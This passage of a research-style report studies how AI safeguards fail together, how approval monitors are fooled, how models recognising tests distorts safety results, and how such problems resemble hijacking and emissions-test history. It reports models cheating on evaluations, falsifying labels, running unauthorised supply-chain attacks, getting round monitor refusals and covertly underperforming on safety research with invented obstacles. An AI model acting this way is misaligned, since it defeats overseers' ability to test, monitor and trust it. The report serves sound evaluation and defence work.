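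Knowing what causes the dependence does not alter how often the safeguards fail together, so the control is mainly useful for deciding what to change. If two filters share a weakness, replacing one with a filter of a different design should help. If they fail together because the model readily gives certain harmful answers, training the model to refuse those requests may help more than adding a third filter.

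The control also needs to be repeated. On Llama-2, the first two runs without safeguards correlated at 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that. A third run lowered the average correlation between runs to 0.30, and eight pairs exceeded that. The correlation was unstable because the attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 behaviours, so a few changes could shift it a lot. The first two Llama-2 runs alone would have seemed to confirm the result on Vicuna, but the third removed that support.

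### Safeguards that agree because they do nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured co-failure by giving all seven safeguards the same 800 requests, which the attacks on Vicuna had produced. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.02 to 1. The perfect correlation was between a text filter and one of the probes, which agreed because both passed every request to Vicuna. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the undefended model in every such comparison, because a safeguard whose results match that model's contributes nothing against the attack being tested.

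A safeguard can stop many requests and still contribute little. On Llama-2, one probe stopped 514 of 800 requests, or 64%, yet its outcomes had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model. Nearly all the requests it stopped would have failed anyway, because Llama-2 would not have given a harmful answer. One of the text filters stopped only 295 requests but changed the outcomes much more, with a correlation of 0.52.

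This creates a problem for developers who count near-misses. If a request gets past a filter and a probe then stops it, the log records a near-miss and the probe seems to have prevented harm. But if the model would have refused the request anyway, the near-miss was less serious than it appears and the probe didn't prevent any harm. Developers can check whether the model would have refused by sending logged requests to a test copy that has no filter or probe.

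### What gets through the assembled safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed next attacked several combinations of safeguards as complete systems. They compared the results with a prediction from the separate tests. The prediction was the share of behaviours that had got past every safeguard in the combination when the attacker faced each one alone. The table gives the percentage of attempts that obtained harmful answers.

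| Safeguards combined | Predicted from separate tests | Measured | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the guard model, on Vicuna | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Both text filters, on Vicuna | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes, on Vicuna | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| One text filter and the wrapper, on Vicuna | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| All except the guard model, on Llama-2 | 1% | 6% | 5% |

The prediction was too optimistic in every row. On Vicuna, 57% of attacks succeeded against six safeguards together, compared with 65% against the best one alone, but this was less than half of the predicted improvement. No pair did better than the better of its two safeguards alone. Multiplying the six separate rates on Vicuna would have given 14%, a much worse estimate, partly because that calculation counts the model's own refusals six times.

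Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, which testing them one at a time does not reveal. Chance probably explains part of the gap, because the prediction counts a behaviour only if every separate attack on it succeeded, and each attack sometimes fails by chance. Two runs against undefended Vicuna would both succeed on about 67% of behaviours, compared with 74% for a single run. The two text filters show a gap of the same size, although between them they stopped at most 7 of the 800 shared requests and so had little opportunity to interact. Whatever the cause, a developer who relied on separate tests would have expected more protection than the assembled system gave.

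Harmless requests provide better evidence of interaction because the attacker's luck doesn't affect the results. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless requests, at least one safeguard led to a refusal in 60 cases. With all seven combined, the system refused 83, including 23 that had not been refused under any single safeguard. It also refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless requests. A chatbot like this would be almost useless, so developers would be unlikely to deploy the combination in this form.

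### A second attacker with a much smaller search

The guard model seemed to be the only strong safeguard, since it reduced successful attacks on Vicuna from 74% to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the test with an attack program that had the same objective but searched differently. The second program tried about 24 candidate requests per behaviour, while the first typically tried 720.

| Safeguard | First attack succeeds | Second attack succeeds |
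|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Wrapper with altered copies | 65% | 19% |
| Instruction to refuse | 75% | 7% |

With so little search, the second program did worse against the undefended model and six of the seven safeguards, but about six times better against the seventh, the guard model. The smaller search can't explain this improvement, because less search should only reduce success. The ranking of the safeguards also changed. The instruction to refuse had no measurable effect on the first attack but was the best defence against the second. A developer who had tested only the first attack might have kept the guard model and discarded the instruction.

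An attacker can use both programs, which between them got past the guard model in 64 of 300 attempts (21%). Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength and its dependence on other safeguards are specific to a particular combination of safeguards, attacker and protected model. These results show the problem of a changing attack mix with measured rather than invented figures. The new mix came from a different program that ran a much smaller search, so the attacker did not need greater resources to find the guard model's weakness.

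### Monitors that read different evidence

Both protected models date from 2023, so results for them may not apply to the latest systems. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested newer models on the narrower task of checking payments proposed by an AI agent. The main experiment used twelve small monitors, one for each combination of four model families and three sources of evidence. One monitor might check a payment against an invoice, while another checked it against the company's own record of the supplier.

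When monitors wrongly approved a fraud, the deciding factor was whether they shared a source. Every attack that reliably fooled monitors into approving a fraud worked through one source and affected only the monitors that read it, regardless of model family. Zanolini found the same pattern with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, though he had not preregistered those tests. Yang's judges all read the same command, which may partly explain why changing the judge's provider made so little difference.

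By contrast, attacks that made monitors block correct payments could affect monitors across all three sources, and their success depended on how well each model resisted manipulation. The three closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google resisted in all but one case. Zanolini therefore proposes approving a payment only when monitors that read at least two different sources agree to it. On new data, this rule was as safe as the best vote-counting rule and blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the vote-counting rule.

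The proposal failed a worst-case test that Zanolini had preregistered. One attack caused so many monitors to reject a correct payment that the remaining approvals all came from a single source. No voting rule using those twelve monitors could then have stopped every fraud while approving every correct payment. Adding a conventional program that compares the payment's fields with the records solved the problem for the attacks he measured. Yang's rules were likewise most useful when combined with judges of a different kind. Zanolini's result applies to actions that a monitor can check against independent records, but many things an AI agent does, such as writing new code, have no such record.

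### Safeguards that almost never fail

Dependence is hardest to measure for the safeguards that developers rely on most. The guard model's correlation with one of the text filters was only 0.11, but that is about as high as it can be with miss rates of 3% and 72%. Virtually every behaviour that got past the guard model also got past the filter. This happened nine times in 300 attempts, and independence would have predicted six or seven, so there are too few cases to distinguish complete overlap from independence.

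If a safeguard never fails in testing, its correlation with other safeguards can't be calculated, because its results don't vary. The guard model on Llama-2 almost never failed. When Alotaibi and Ahmed compared its results between pairs of runs, the correlations were −0.01, −0.01 and 0.70. All seven safeguards together stopped all 300 attempts on Llama-2. This puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of successful attacks at about 1.2%, but gives no information about dependence. Alotaibi and Ahmed had chosen Vicuna as their main model because its defences fail often enough to measure. They describe finding a method that works for strong safeguards as an open problem.

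Grading errors become more serious as failures become rarer. An AI model graded whether each answer was harmful, and when given the same material twice, it changed its verdict in 4.7% of cases. Two different AI graders agreed on between 78% and 87% of answers on Vicuna. One of the researchers graded 618 answers, mostly cases that had been difficult for the AI, without seeing its verdicts. The researcher counted 494 as harmful, while the automated grading had counted 402. Substituting these human verdicts left the main comparison unchanged, with no pair of the six weaker safeguards above the undefended control. Errors of a few percent can't account for the difference between 3% and 74%, but they could hide a joint failure rate of one in a thousand.

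More testing helps, but the number of attempts needed grows quickly as the limit on dependence gets tighter. Suppose two safeguards each miss one attempt in 1,000. A developer who saw no joint failures in about 3,700 attempts could rule out complete overlap between their failures with 95% confidence. Ruling out a beta factor above 5% would take more than 70,000 attempts without a joint failure. If each attempt required as much search as Alotaibi and Ahmed's first attack, the developer would have to examine more than 50 million candidate requests, and the result would apply only to that method of attack.

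## Experiments on AI models that recognise tests

Running an attack program more often gives a better estimate of its success rate, because the program works the same way whether or not anyone counts its successes. More runs may not improve the estimate for an AI model that can tell a test from ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that someone is testing it. If this recognition changes the model's behaviour, its test results can misrepresent how it behaves in ordinary use. Similarly, some diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and made the cars run cleaner during them than on the road.

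The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises tests. Let a be the share of test runs in which it does, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and r₀ its rate in the rest. The test then measures

measured rate = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀

Suppose the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, never mistakes ordinary use for a test, and otherwise behaves the same in tests and ordinary use. If it recognises a fraction a of tests, its misbehaviour rate in ordinary use is r₀, which is 1/(1 − a) times the measured rate. A model that recognised 10% of tests would misbehave about 1.1 times as often in ordinary use as in tests. The factor would be 2 at 50% and 100 at 99%. If the model recognised every test, the results would contain no information about r₀, as with the trigger that stays off during testing.

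This correction can fail in either direction. If a model mainly recognises the tests that offer a serious temptation, the unrecognised runs reveal little about how it would respond to a real temptation. r₁ can also be higher than r₀, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may see no harm in breaking things.

### How developers measure recognition

Most measurements rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new model, reports several. For the largest, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, had Astra produce that turn, and used another model to simulate what the files and programs would return. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6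 Sol. In the original sessions, which came from several models, the rate was 0.76%.

Astra and Sol received the same tasks and the same simulated tools, so the difference between 9.6% and 2.8% comes from the models. The gap between either figure and 0.76% is harder to interpret because both the models and the surroundings had changed. OpenAI prefers a different check on realism, in which it showed Sol a real and a simulated version of the same session and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated version of Astra's sessions 42.6% of the time, where 50% would have meant that it couldn't tell them apart. This is fairly reassuring, but it measures Sol's ability to spot a simulation, and Astra may be better at it.

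OpenAI also counted serious misbehaviour in these sessions, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of Sol's, or 53% fewer for Astra. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown awareness of a test, Astra had about 57% fewer flagged sessions, so stated awareness doesn't explain its better result on the remaining tasks.

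Test recognition could still matter on the tasks that OpenAI dropped. Astra showed awareness of being tested in about 5,200 sessions. If this prevented serious misbehaviour in 39 of them (0.75%) and made no difference to Sol, the two models would have had equal totals without it. But without that awareness, Astra would have had to misbehave in those sessions at about twelve times its overall rate. This seems unlikely if it noticed tests at random, but less so if it mainly noticed those where it was more likely to misbehave.

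Recognition was much more common in tests that researchers had designed to tempt the model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, ran Astra in six such environments over three days. Astra expressed awareness of the test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5, an older model, did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting.

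In one of Apollo's environments, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that, given Astra's awareness of being tested and the short time available, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. The simple correction is more favourable to Astra. If Astra recognised half the runs as tests and behaved perfectly in them, its rate in the other half would be 0.34%, still about a hundredth of Sol's. Apollo's caution makes more sense if Astra recognised many tests without writing that it had.

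OpenAI found that Astra writes shorter reasoning than Sol, sometimes almost none, and is better at controlling what it writes. In one set of exercises, OpenAI told the models to follow an arbitrary rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Counting written mentions of tests is therefore likely to miss more cases of recognition in Astra than in Sol. Astra mentioned tests more often despite writing less, which suggests that the increase in recognition is real and larger than the counts show.

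Researchers can also look for recognition by recording a model's internal activity during tests and real use, then checking whether they can tell the two apart. Anthropic found that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished evaluations from real use, and that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did, but Anthropic observed only modest effects on behaviour. A difference in internal activity shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, since tests also tend to differ from real conversations in topic and length.

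The trend has continued at OpenAI, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, with similar results on most alignment tests. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and infers that future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. That goes beyond the evidence, but even a rise in the recognition rate from 50% to 90% would increase the largest possible error under the simple correction from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10.

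### Suppressing recognition inside the model

A model that mentions a test and then behaves well might have behaved well anyway. OpenAI tries to identify when awareness of the test changed the behaviour by counting what it calls oversight gaming, in which a model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Another model reads the reasoning and judges whether the awareness led to the behaviour, but OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement doesn't establish causation. To measure the effect of recognition, researchers have to vary the model's recognition of the test while keeping the test the same.

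Anthropic has used a method called steering to study how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Researchers give the model some examples that look like tests and some that don't, and compute the average difference in its internal activity. They take this difference, which is a direction in the space of possible activity, to represent recognition. They then weaken the activity along that direction while the model answers test questions, and compare its behaviour with and without the change.

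thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's result for that model. Suppressing recognition led to "modest increases" in misuse and in cooperation with harmful instructions from whoever had set up the system, with limited effects on other tests. Anthropic tried the same thing with Claude Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card, cooperation with misuse again increased, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with recognition suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 did without any suppression.

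These comparisons measure how one intervention changes behaviour in a given set of tests. That effect equals the difference between tests and ordinary use only if the intervention removes recognition completely and changes nothing else, and the tests offer the same temptations as ordinary use. The intervention probably didn't remove recognition completely in Opus 4.6, since thezvi reports that steering made the model write less about being in a test but had much less effect on recognition that it didn't write down.

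If researchers can measure how much recognition remains, they can partly correct for it. Suppose suppression lowers the share of runs in which the model recognises the test from 40% to 20%, and misbehaviour rises from 3% to 4%. Removing half the recognition added one percentage point, so removing the other half should add another, for a rate of 5% with no recognition. Putting 5% into the formula for r₀ gives r₁ = 0, meaning the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test.

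The same arithmetic can expose a faulty experiment. If misbehaviour had risen from 3% to 5%, r₀ would be 7% and r₁ would be −3%. A negative rate is impossible, so unless the result was due to chance, the intervention must have done something besides removing recognition. For example, it might have made the model less likely to detect anything wrong with a request. Steering with the same strength along a random direction would show how much misbehaviour comes simply from disturbing the model.

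Anthropic raises the related possibility that Opus 4.6 recognises misuse partly by suspecting that a request is a test, in which case the suspicion would also protect against real misuse. A dangerous request might make the model suspect either a test or a criminal, and it would refuse in both cases. The increase after suppression would then be weak evidence of what the unaltered model does in ordinary use. thezvi remarks that this shouldn't be very hard to check. One way would be to replay requests from people known to have misused the system and see whether the unaltered model shows the same suspicion and refuses.

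The small change in deception after suppression could also mean either that the model had no hidden inclination to deceive or that it still recognised the tests in some way that steering didn't reach. hugobowne describes a chart of six steering conditions for Mythos Preview in which recognition and misbehaviour tended to rise together. If recognition mainly restrained the model, misbehaviour should fall as recognition rises. Six conditions are too few to settle anything, but they are a reason to doubt that recognition simply switches the model between good and bad behaviour.

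### A score that depends on how evaluators count cheating

Tests of ability have a similar problem when a model exploits the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs (METR, 2026).

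| How METR counts detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task rules out. Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task. On others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden checks. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software.

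An invented example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It cheats on four, and of the other six it solves three and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluators discard those four attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the success rate falls by ten percentage points each time the task length doubles, the model reaches 50% at task lengths of 4, 16 or 64 hours respectively, a sixteenfold range.

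Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. Discarding attempts with cheating assumes that it would otherwise have succeeded about as often as it did on similar tasks without cheating, although models probably cheat more when a task is too hard for them. Discarding also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit in the middle row exceeds five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success instead measures the ability to get a passing grade by any means.

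More runs of the same kind would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which rule is right. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It instead judged Sol's abilities by the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

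Safety tests that a model recognises raise the same scoring question. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests, sees no misbehaviour, and finds that the model recognised 400 of them. If the developer counts all the runs as valid, the 95% upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour is about 0.4%. If the developer discards the recognised runs, the limit is about 0.6%. If the developer counts them all as misbehaviour, because the model might have misbehaved had it not recognised the test, the limit is over 40%. That worst case is far-fetched for most models, but ruling it out requires evidence from outside the 1,000 tests, such as a suppression experiment.

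### How rates change between model versions

A developer with a reliable estimate for one model may soon replace it with another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether several OpenAI models would carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people build on. The models worked on difficult security exercises in a simulation that seemed to give them internet access by accident. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

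According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity. If the zero for GPT-5.5 came from 500 runs, the upper limit on its rate would be about 0.7%. Sol's rate would then be more than eight times that limit, and Astra's rate was nearly five times Sol's.

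Most of the tests in OpenAI's system card moved in the opposite direction.

| Test | What counts as misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard hacking exercises with a planted target | Attacking the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| A monitor has refused a command | Trying to get round the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| The system has denied access | Looking for another way in | 64% | 19% |
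| Replayed coding tasks | Serious misbehaviour | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Apollo's research task | Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| AISI's simulated security exercises | Completing an unauthorised attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

No single factor converts Sol's rates into Astra's. A developer who had measured the change from Sol to Astra on the first five tests would have expected fewer attacks in the sixth. OpenAI built its test with the planted target after Sol and other agents had attacked a real company, and in that test Astra often speculated about whether the task was deliberately impossible. AISI based its test on supply-chain attacks that models had made on real software projects. The two tests gave opposite results even though they look alike.

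One possible reason is that AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks. *Lessons from a Chimp* distinguishes propensity, the tendency to attempt something, from capability, the ability to carry it out. Astra is much better than Sol at finding and exploiting security flaws, so it would complete more attacks even if it attempted no more of them. If both models attempted an attack in 35% of runs, completion rates of 18% for Sol and 83% for Astra would produce the reported figures. Both explanations may be partly right, and knowing how often each model attempted an attack would help to separate them.

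Small changes to the instructions also had a large effect. OpenAI gives a lower figure for Astra from AISI's evaluation, 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%), when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds. The difference from 29.2% presumably reflects a different set-up or way of counting. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). This thirtyfold drop is far larger than the change from Sol to Astra, so neither figure should be treated as Astra's rate of attack independent of the instructions.

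AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that no real system is at risk, the 29.2% overstates how often it would attack in ordinary use. But in some earlier incidents, models from other developers had stated that real parts of their environment were simulated, and then attacked them. A model that makes this mistake could do real damage even if it attacks only what it believes is simulated.

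### Recognising a test and intending to deceive

In AISI's simulation, Astra created fake identities, built trust with useful contributions and then submitted malicious code. Yet in 81% of runs it also tried to ask the user for permission to take certain actions. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A model with a secret plan against its developer would be unlikely to reveal the plan and ask for consent. Astra seems to have deceived the simulated programmers to complete its task while being fairly open with the user.

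*Lessons from a Chimp*, whose authors work at AISI, breaks the claim that an AI system schemes into four parts: that it has goals people don't want it to have, that it pursues them without instructions to do so or against instructions, that it knows people object and uses subterfuge for that reason, and that it knows it is an AI system and acts to influence its own training. Evidence for one part is not evidence for the others. Recognising a test bears mainly on the fourth part, for which it is necessary but far from sufficient, because a system can recognise a test without acting to influence its training.

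OpenAI makes a similar distinction. It uses the term metagaming for any reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task itself. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by choosing moves using knowledge their characters don't have. OpenAI does not consider metagaming harmful in itself, but studies it because a model would need it to get around monitoring and because the reasoning may become harder to see as training continues.

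The sceptics object to the methods as well as the definitions. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herb Terrace tried to teach language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He did not notice that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they expected until he had recorded and analysed every interaction. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs, was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Earlier researchers had collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" at a swan, but had not asked how often such combinations would occur by chance.

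*Lessons from a Chimp* finds similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs, said that nothing else mattered, and then let them discover that the developers wanted something different. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. They may have had a hidden drive to resist control, or they may simply have been following an emphatic instruction. To tell the difference, researchers need to run control conditions, such as the same situation without that instruction, and state in advance what ordinary behaviour would look like.

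Some of the 2026 experiments meet part of this demand. AISI compared three models over hundreds of runs and varied the wording of the instructions. Apollo ran its labelling task another 20,000 times with an explanation of the harm that false labels would cause, and Astra falsified no labels. This suggests that its few earlier false labels depended on how it understood the stakes. A model secretly determined to corrupt the data would have had no reason to stop, unless the explanation also made it suspect a test. The suppression experiments add a comparison that the earlier studies lacked, and they are evidence that recognition affects some behaviour, but they don't show that any model pursues a hidden goal.

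Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI detected this and told METR. METR finds this reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR adds that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. Astra fits that description in several of OpenAI's tests, where it misbehaved less, showed more awareness and gave less informative reasoning.

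METR's position can be tested in principle, although a sceptic could object, with some justification, that it counts both good and bad behaviour against a model. Researchers could suppress Astra's ability to recognise tests, or observe it in situations it has no reason to suspect. Its improvement should persist under these conditions if training has made it better behaved, and shrink if training has only made it better at noticing tests. METR argues that outsiders can't check this in an ordinary evaluation before release, because it requires deep access to the developer's systems.

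A frequency-based estimate can be wrong because a system behaves differently in tests and in ordinary use, even if it has no intent to deceive. A car's software has no intentions, but tests still gave the wrong figure for the car's emissions on the road. Intent does affect later behaviour, because a system that is hiding something may wait for an opportunity and leave few near-misses, while one that only responds to cues will keep responding to them in the same way.

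A recent case shows how hard it can be to tell which kind of system a developer has. UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research by Astra in its unprompted tests. But thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI researchers who, when using Astra for safety work, noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, Astra's reasoning showed no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

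The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks and varied only the description. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that the difference was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra treats the safety tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly. If so, Astra should do just as badly on capabilities research that looks equally suspicious, and better on safety research when given a convincing explanation of why the work is legitimate.

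## Historical records of adaptation: aircraft hijackings and diesel emissions tests

Nobody has established whether Astra underperformed on safety research deliberately. In two older cases, there is less doubt that people were responding to a safeguard, and the records cover years. In January 1973, American airlines had to start searching every passenger for weapons, which potential hijackers then had to take into account. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could detect an emissions test. The hijacking counts from before the searches were accurate, but they became a poor guide once the searches began. The emissions figures misrepresented ordinary driving from the start.

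### American hijackings before and after 1973

Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counted hijackings and failed attempts in the United States and elsewhere.

| Period | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–67 | 8 | 19 |
| 1968–72 | 124 | 174 |
| 1973–76 | 11 | 56 |

The aims of American hijackers changed even before the searches began. In 1969, 96% of them were trying to reach Cuba, but by 1972 only 25% were, and others wanted money. In November 1971, a man using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000, and nobody has found him. Seventeen people tried to copy him, and none got away with it. The high count of hijackings for 1968 to 1972 therefore combines at least two kinds of crime with different histories.

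An analyst who projected the average rate of those five years would have predicted 93 American hijackings between January 1973 and September 1976. If hijackings had kept occurring at random at that rate, the number would almost certainly have fallen between about 68 and 118, but there were 11. More years of data at the old rate would have narrowed the predicted range but left it centered near 93.

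Landes made a more careful calculation, using data up to 1972 to relate the number of hijackings in each quarter to the chance of capture, the chance of prison, the length of sentences and other factors. He estimated that there would have been between 52 and 71 hijackings if the airlines had not searched everyone and the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level of 81%. He therefore credited the searches and the higher risk of capture with preventing 41 to 60 hijackings.

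Hijacking might also have been a fad that was ending anyway. It became rarer outside the United States too, and if American hijackings had fallen in the same proportion as foreign ones, there would have been about 40. That leaves only 29 prevented hijackings to attribute to American measures, though this understates their effect if other countries were also tightening security. Landes tested the fad explanation by checking whether American capture rates and sentences also "explained" foreign hijackings, as they should have if their link with American hijackings was only a coincidence of timing. He found that they didn't.

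A treaty also makes it harder to isolate the effect of the searches. On 15 February 1973, six weeks after the searches became compulsory, the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers. Landes thought the treaty mattered less than the searches, because so few hijackers were still heading for Cuba.

The searches may also have changed how well the next safeguard worked, which was the crew and police's ability to end a hijacking under way. Before 1973, a hijacker's threats were fairly believable. Landes points out that a hijacker who claimed to have a gun after passing through a search was more likely to be bluffing. Between 1973 and 1976, the authorities caught every hijacker, compared with an average of 45% in the peak years. An analyst who multiplied the miss rate of the searches by the old escape rate would therefore have predicted too many successful hijackings. It is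 less clear that the searches improved on the 1972 capture rate of 81%, because at that rate the authorities would still have had about a 10% chance of catching the hijackers in all eleven hijackings.

The record does not show how many people the searches stopped. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted only hijackers who had got past the security gate, so the official count left out anyone caught with a gun at the ticket counter. Such cases are the most direct near-misses for the new safeguard, and without them the count alone cannot distinguish people who stayed at home from people the guards turned back.

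### Whether attackers moved to other targets

A fall in hijackings is less of a success if the same people took hostages elsewhere. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined this using quarterly counts of several types of transnational terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. Their method combines vector autoregression with intervention analysis. An autoregression predicts a series from its own recent past, and the vector version predicts several series from each other's past as well. An intervention is a variable that equals 0 before a policy begins and 1 afterwards. With only hijackings, H, and kidnappings, K, and a memory of one quarter, the equation for hijackings would be

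H this quarter = a + b × (H last quarter) + c × (K last quarter) + d × M + chance

where M switches from 0 to 1 when airports install metal detectors. Kidnappings have an equation of the same form, with their own coefficients.

The coefficient d is the immediate change in hijackings. If d is −6, b is 0.4 and c is 0, hijackings fall by 6 in the first quarter. Because each quarter's total partly depends on the last, the fall then grows towards 6/(1 − 0.4), or 10 per quarter. A positive coefficient on M in the kidnapping equation would suggest that some attackers had switched to kidnapping. This model is better than comparing averages before and after 1973 because it allows for attacks coming in waves.

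Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but increased kidnappings, sieges with hostages, and assassinations. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges but increased assassinations in the long run. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) had already reported that other hostage-taking rose after metal detectors were introduced, and found no discernible effect from international agreements.

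According to Bocchino's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, terrorists replaced hijackings one for one with kidnappings and other hostage-taking, so the total number of terrorist incidents did not change. The article is the University of Alabama's summary of work by Enders, who was a professor there, and it gives no margin of error. The claim also does not fit easily with the finding that attacks on diplomats fell, because other attacks would have had to make up for both decreases to keep the total level.

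The timing also leaves some doubt about the cause, because a quarterly variable that switches on at the start of 1973 picks up anything else that changed in that quarter, including the treaty with Cuba. The data cover 20 quarters before the metal detectors, when hijacking was at its peak, and 64 after. Part of the measured fall in hijackings could be a return to normal, and part of the rise in other attacks could have come from groups that formed later and had never considered hijacking an aircraft.

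Dugan and colleagues collected data on 1,101 attempted hijackings around the world from 1931 to 2003, with the fullest information on 828 that took place before 1986, and modelled the time between attempts. If a policy deters hijackers, the gaps should get longer. Metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints lengthened the gaps, and fewer hijackers headed for Cuba after it made hijacking a crime. But when the researchers analysed terrorist and non-terrorist hijackings separately, they found that the policies significantly reduced only the non-terrorist ones.

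Taken literally, this contradicts one-for-one displacement, because terrorists who went on hijacking aircraft as before had no abandoned hijackings to replace with kidnappings. But the conflict may be smaller than it looks. A fall that is not statistically significant can still be real, especially in a small group of cases. The two studies also used different criteria. Enders and Sandler counted attacks that involved more than one country, while Dugan and colleagues classified hijackers by their apparent purpose.

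Both studies are compatible with the idea that hijackers' goals determined whether they switched to other kinds of attack. Kidnapping an ambassador would not get someone a free flight to Cuba, but a group seeking publicity or the release of prisoners could pursue those goals through kidnapping or other attacks. Suppose the searches prevented 50 hijackings, 10 of them by terrorists. If every terrorist switched to another kind of attack and nobody else did, displacement would be 100% among terrorists but only 20% overall.

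The difference affects whether the searches were worth the money. Landes estimated that they cost between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking prevented. With 20% displacement, the cost of preventing one attack of any kind would be 25% higher. With complete displacement, the searches would have changed the type of attack without reducing the total number.

Even the number of attacks can be misleading, because some types do more harm than others. According to NSF, the American science-funding agency, Sandler concluded that when terrorists turned from fortified buildings to people, there may have been fewer recorded incidents but greater human harm. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that evaluates crime-prevention measures, rates metal detectors and passenger screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. That rating is reasonable for hijackings, but it doesn't cover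 attacks elsewhere.

An analyst who relied on the frequencies before 1973 would have forecast far too many hijackings and, if Enders and Sandler are right, too few kidnappings and assassinations, because the safeguard changed the mix of attacks. If one other attack replaced each prevented hijacking, the analyst might have forecast the total correctly and still sent guards to the wrong places.

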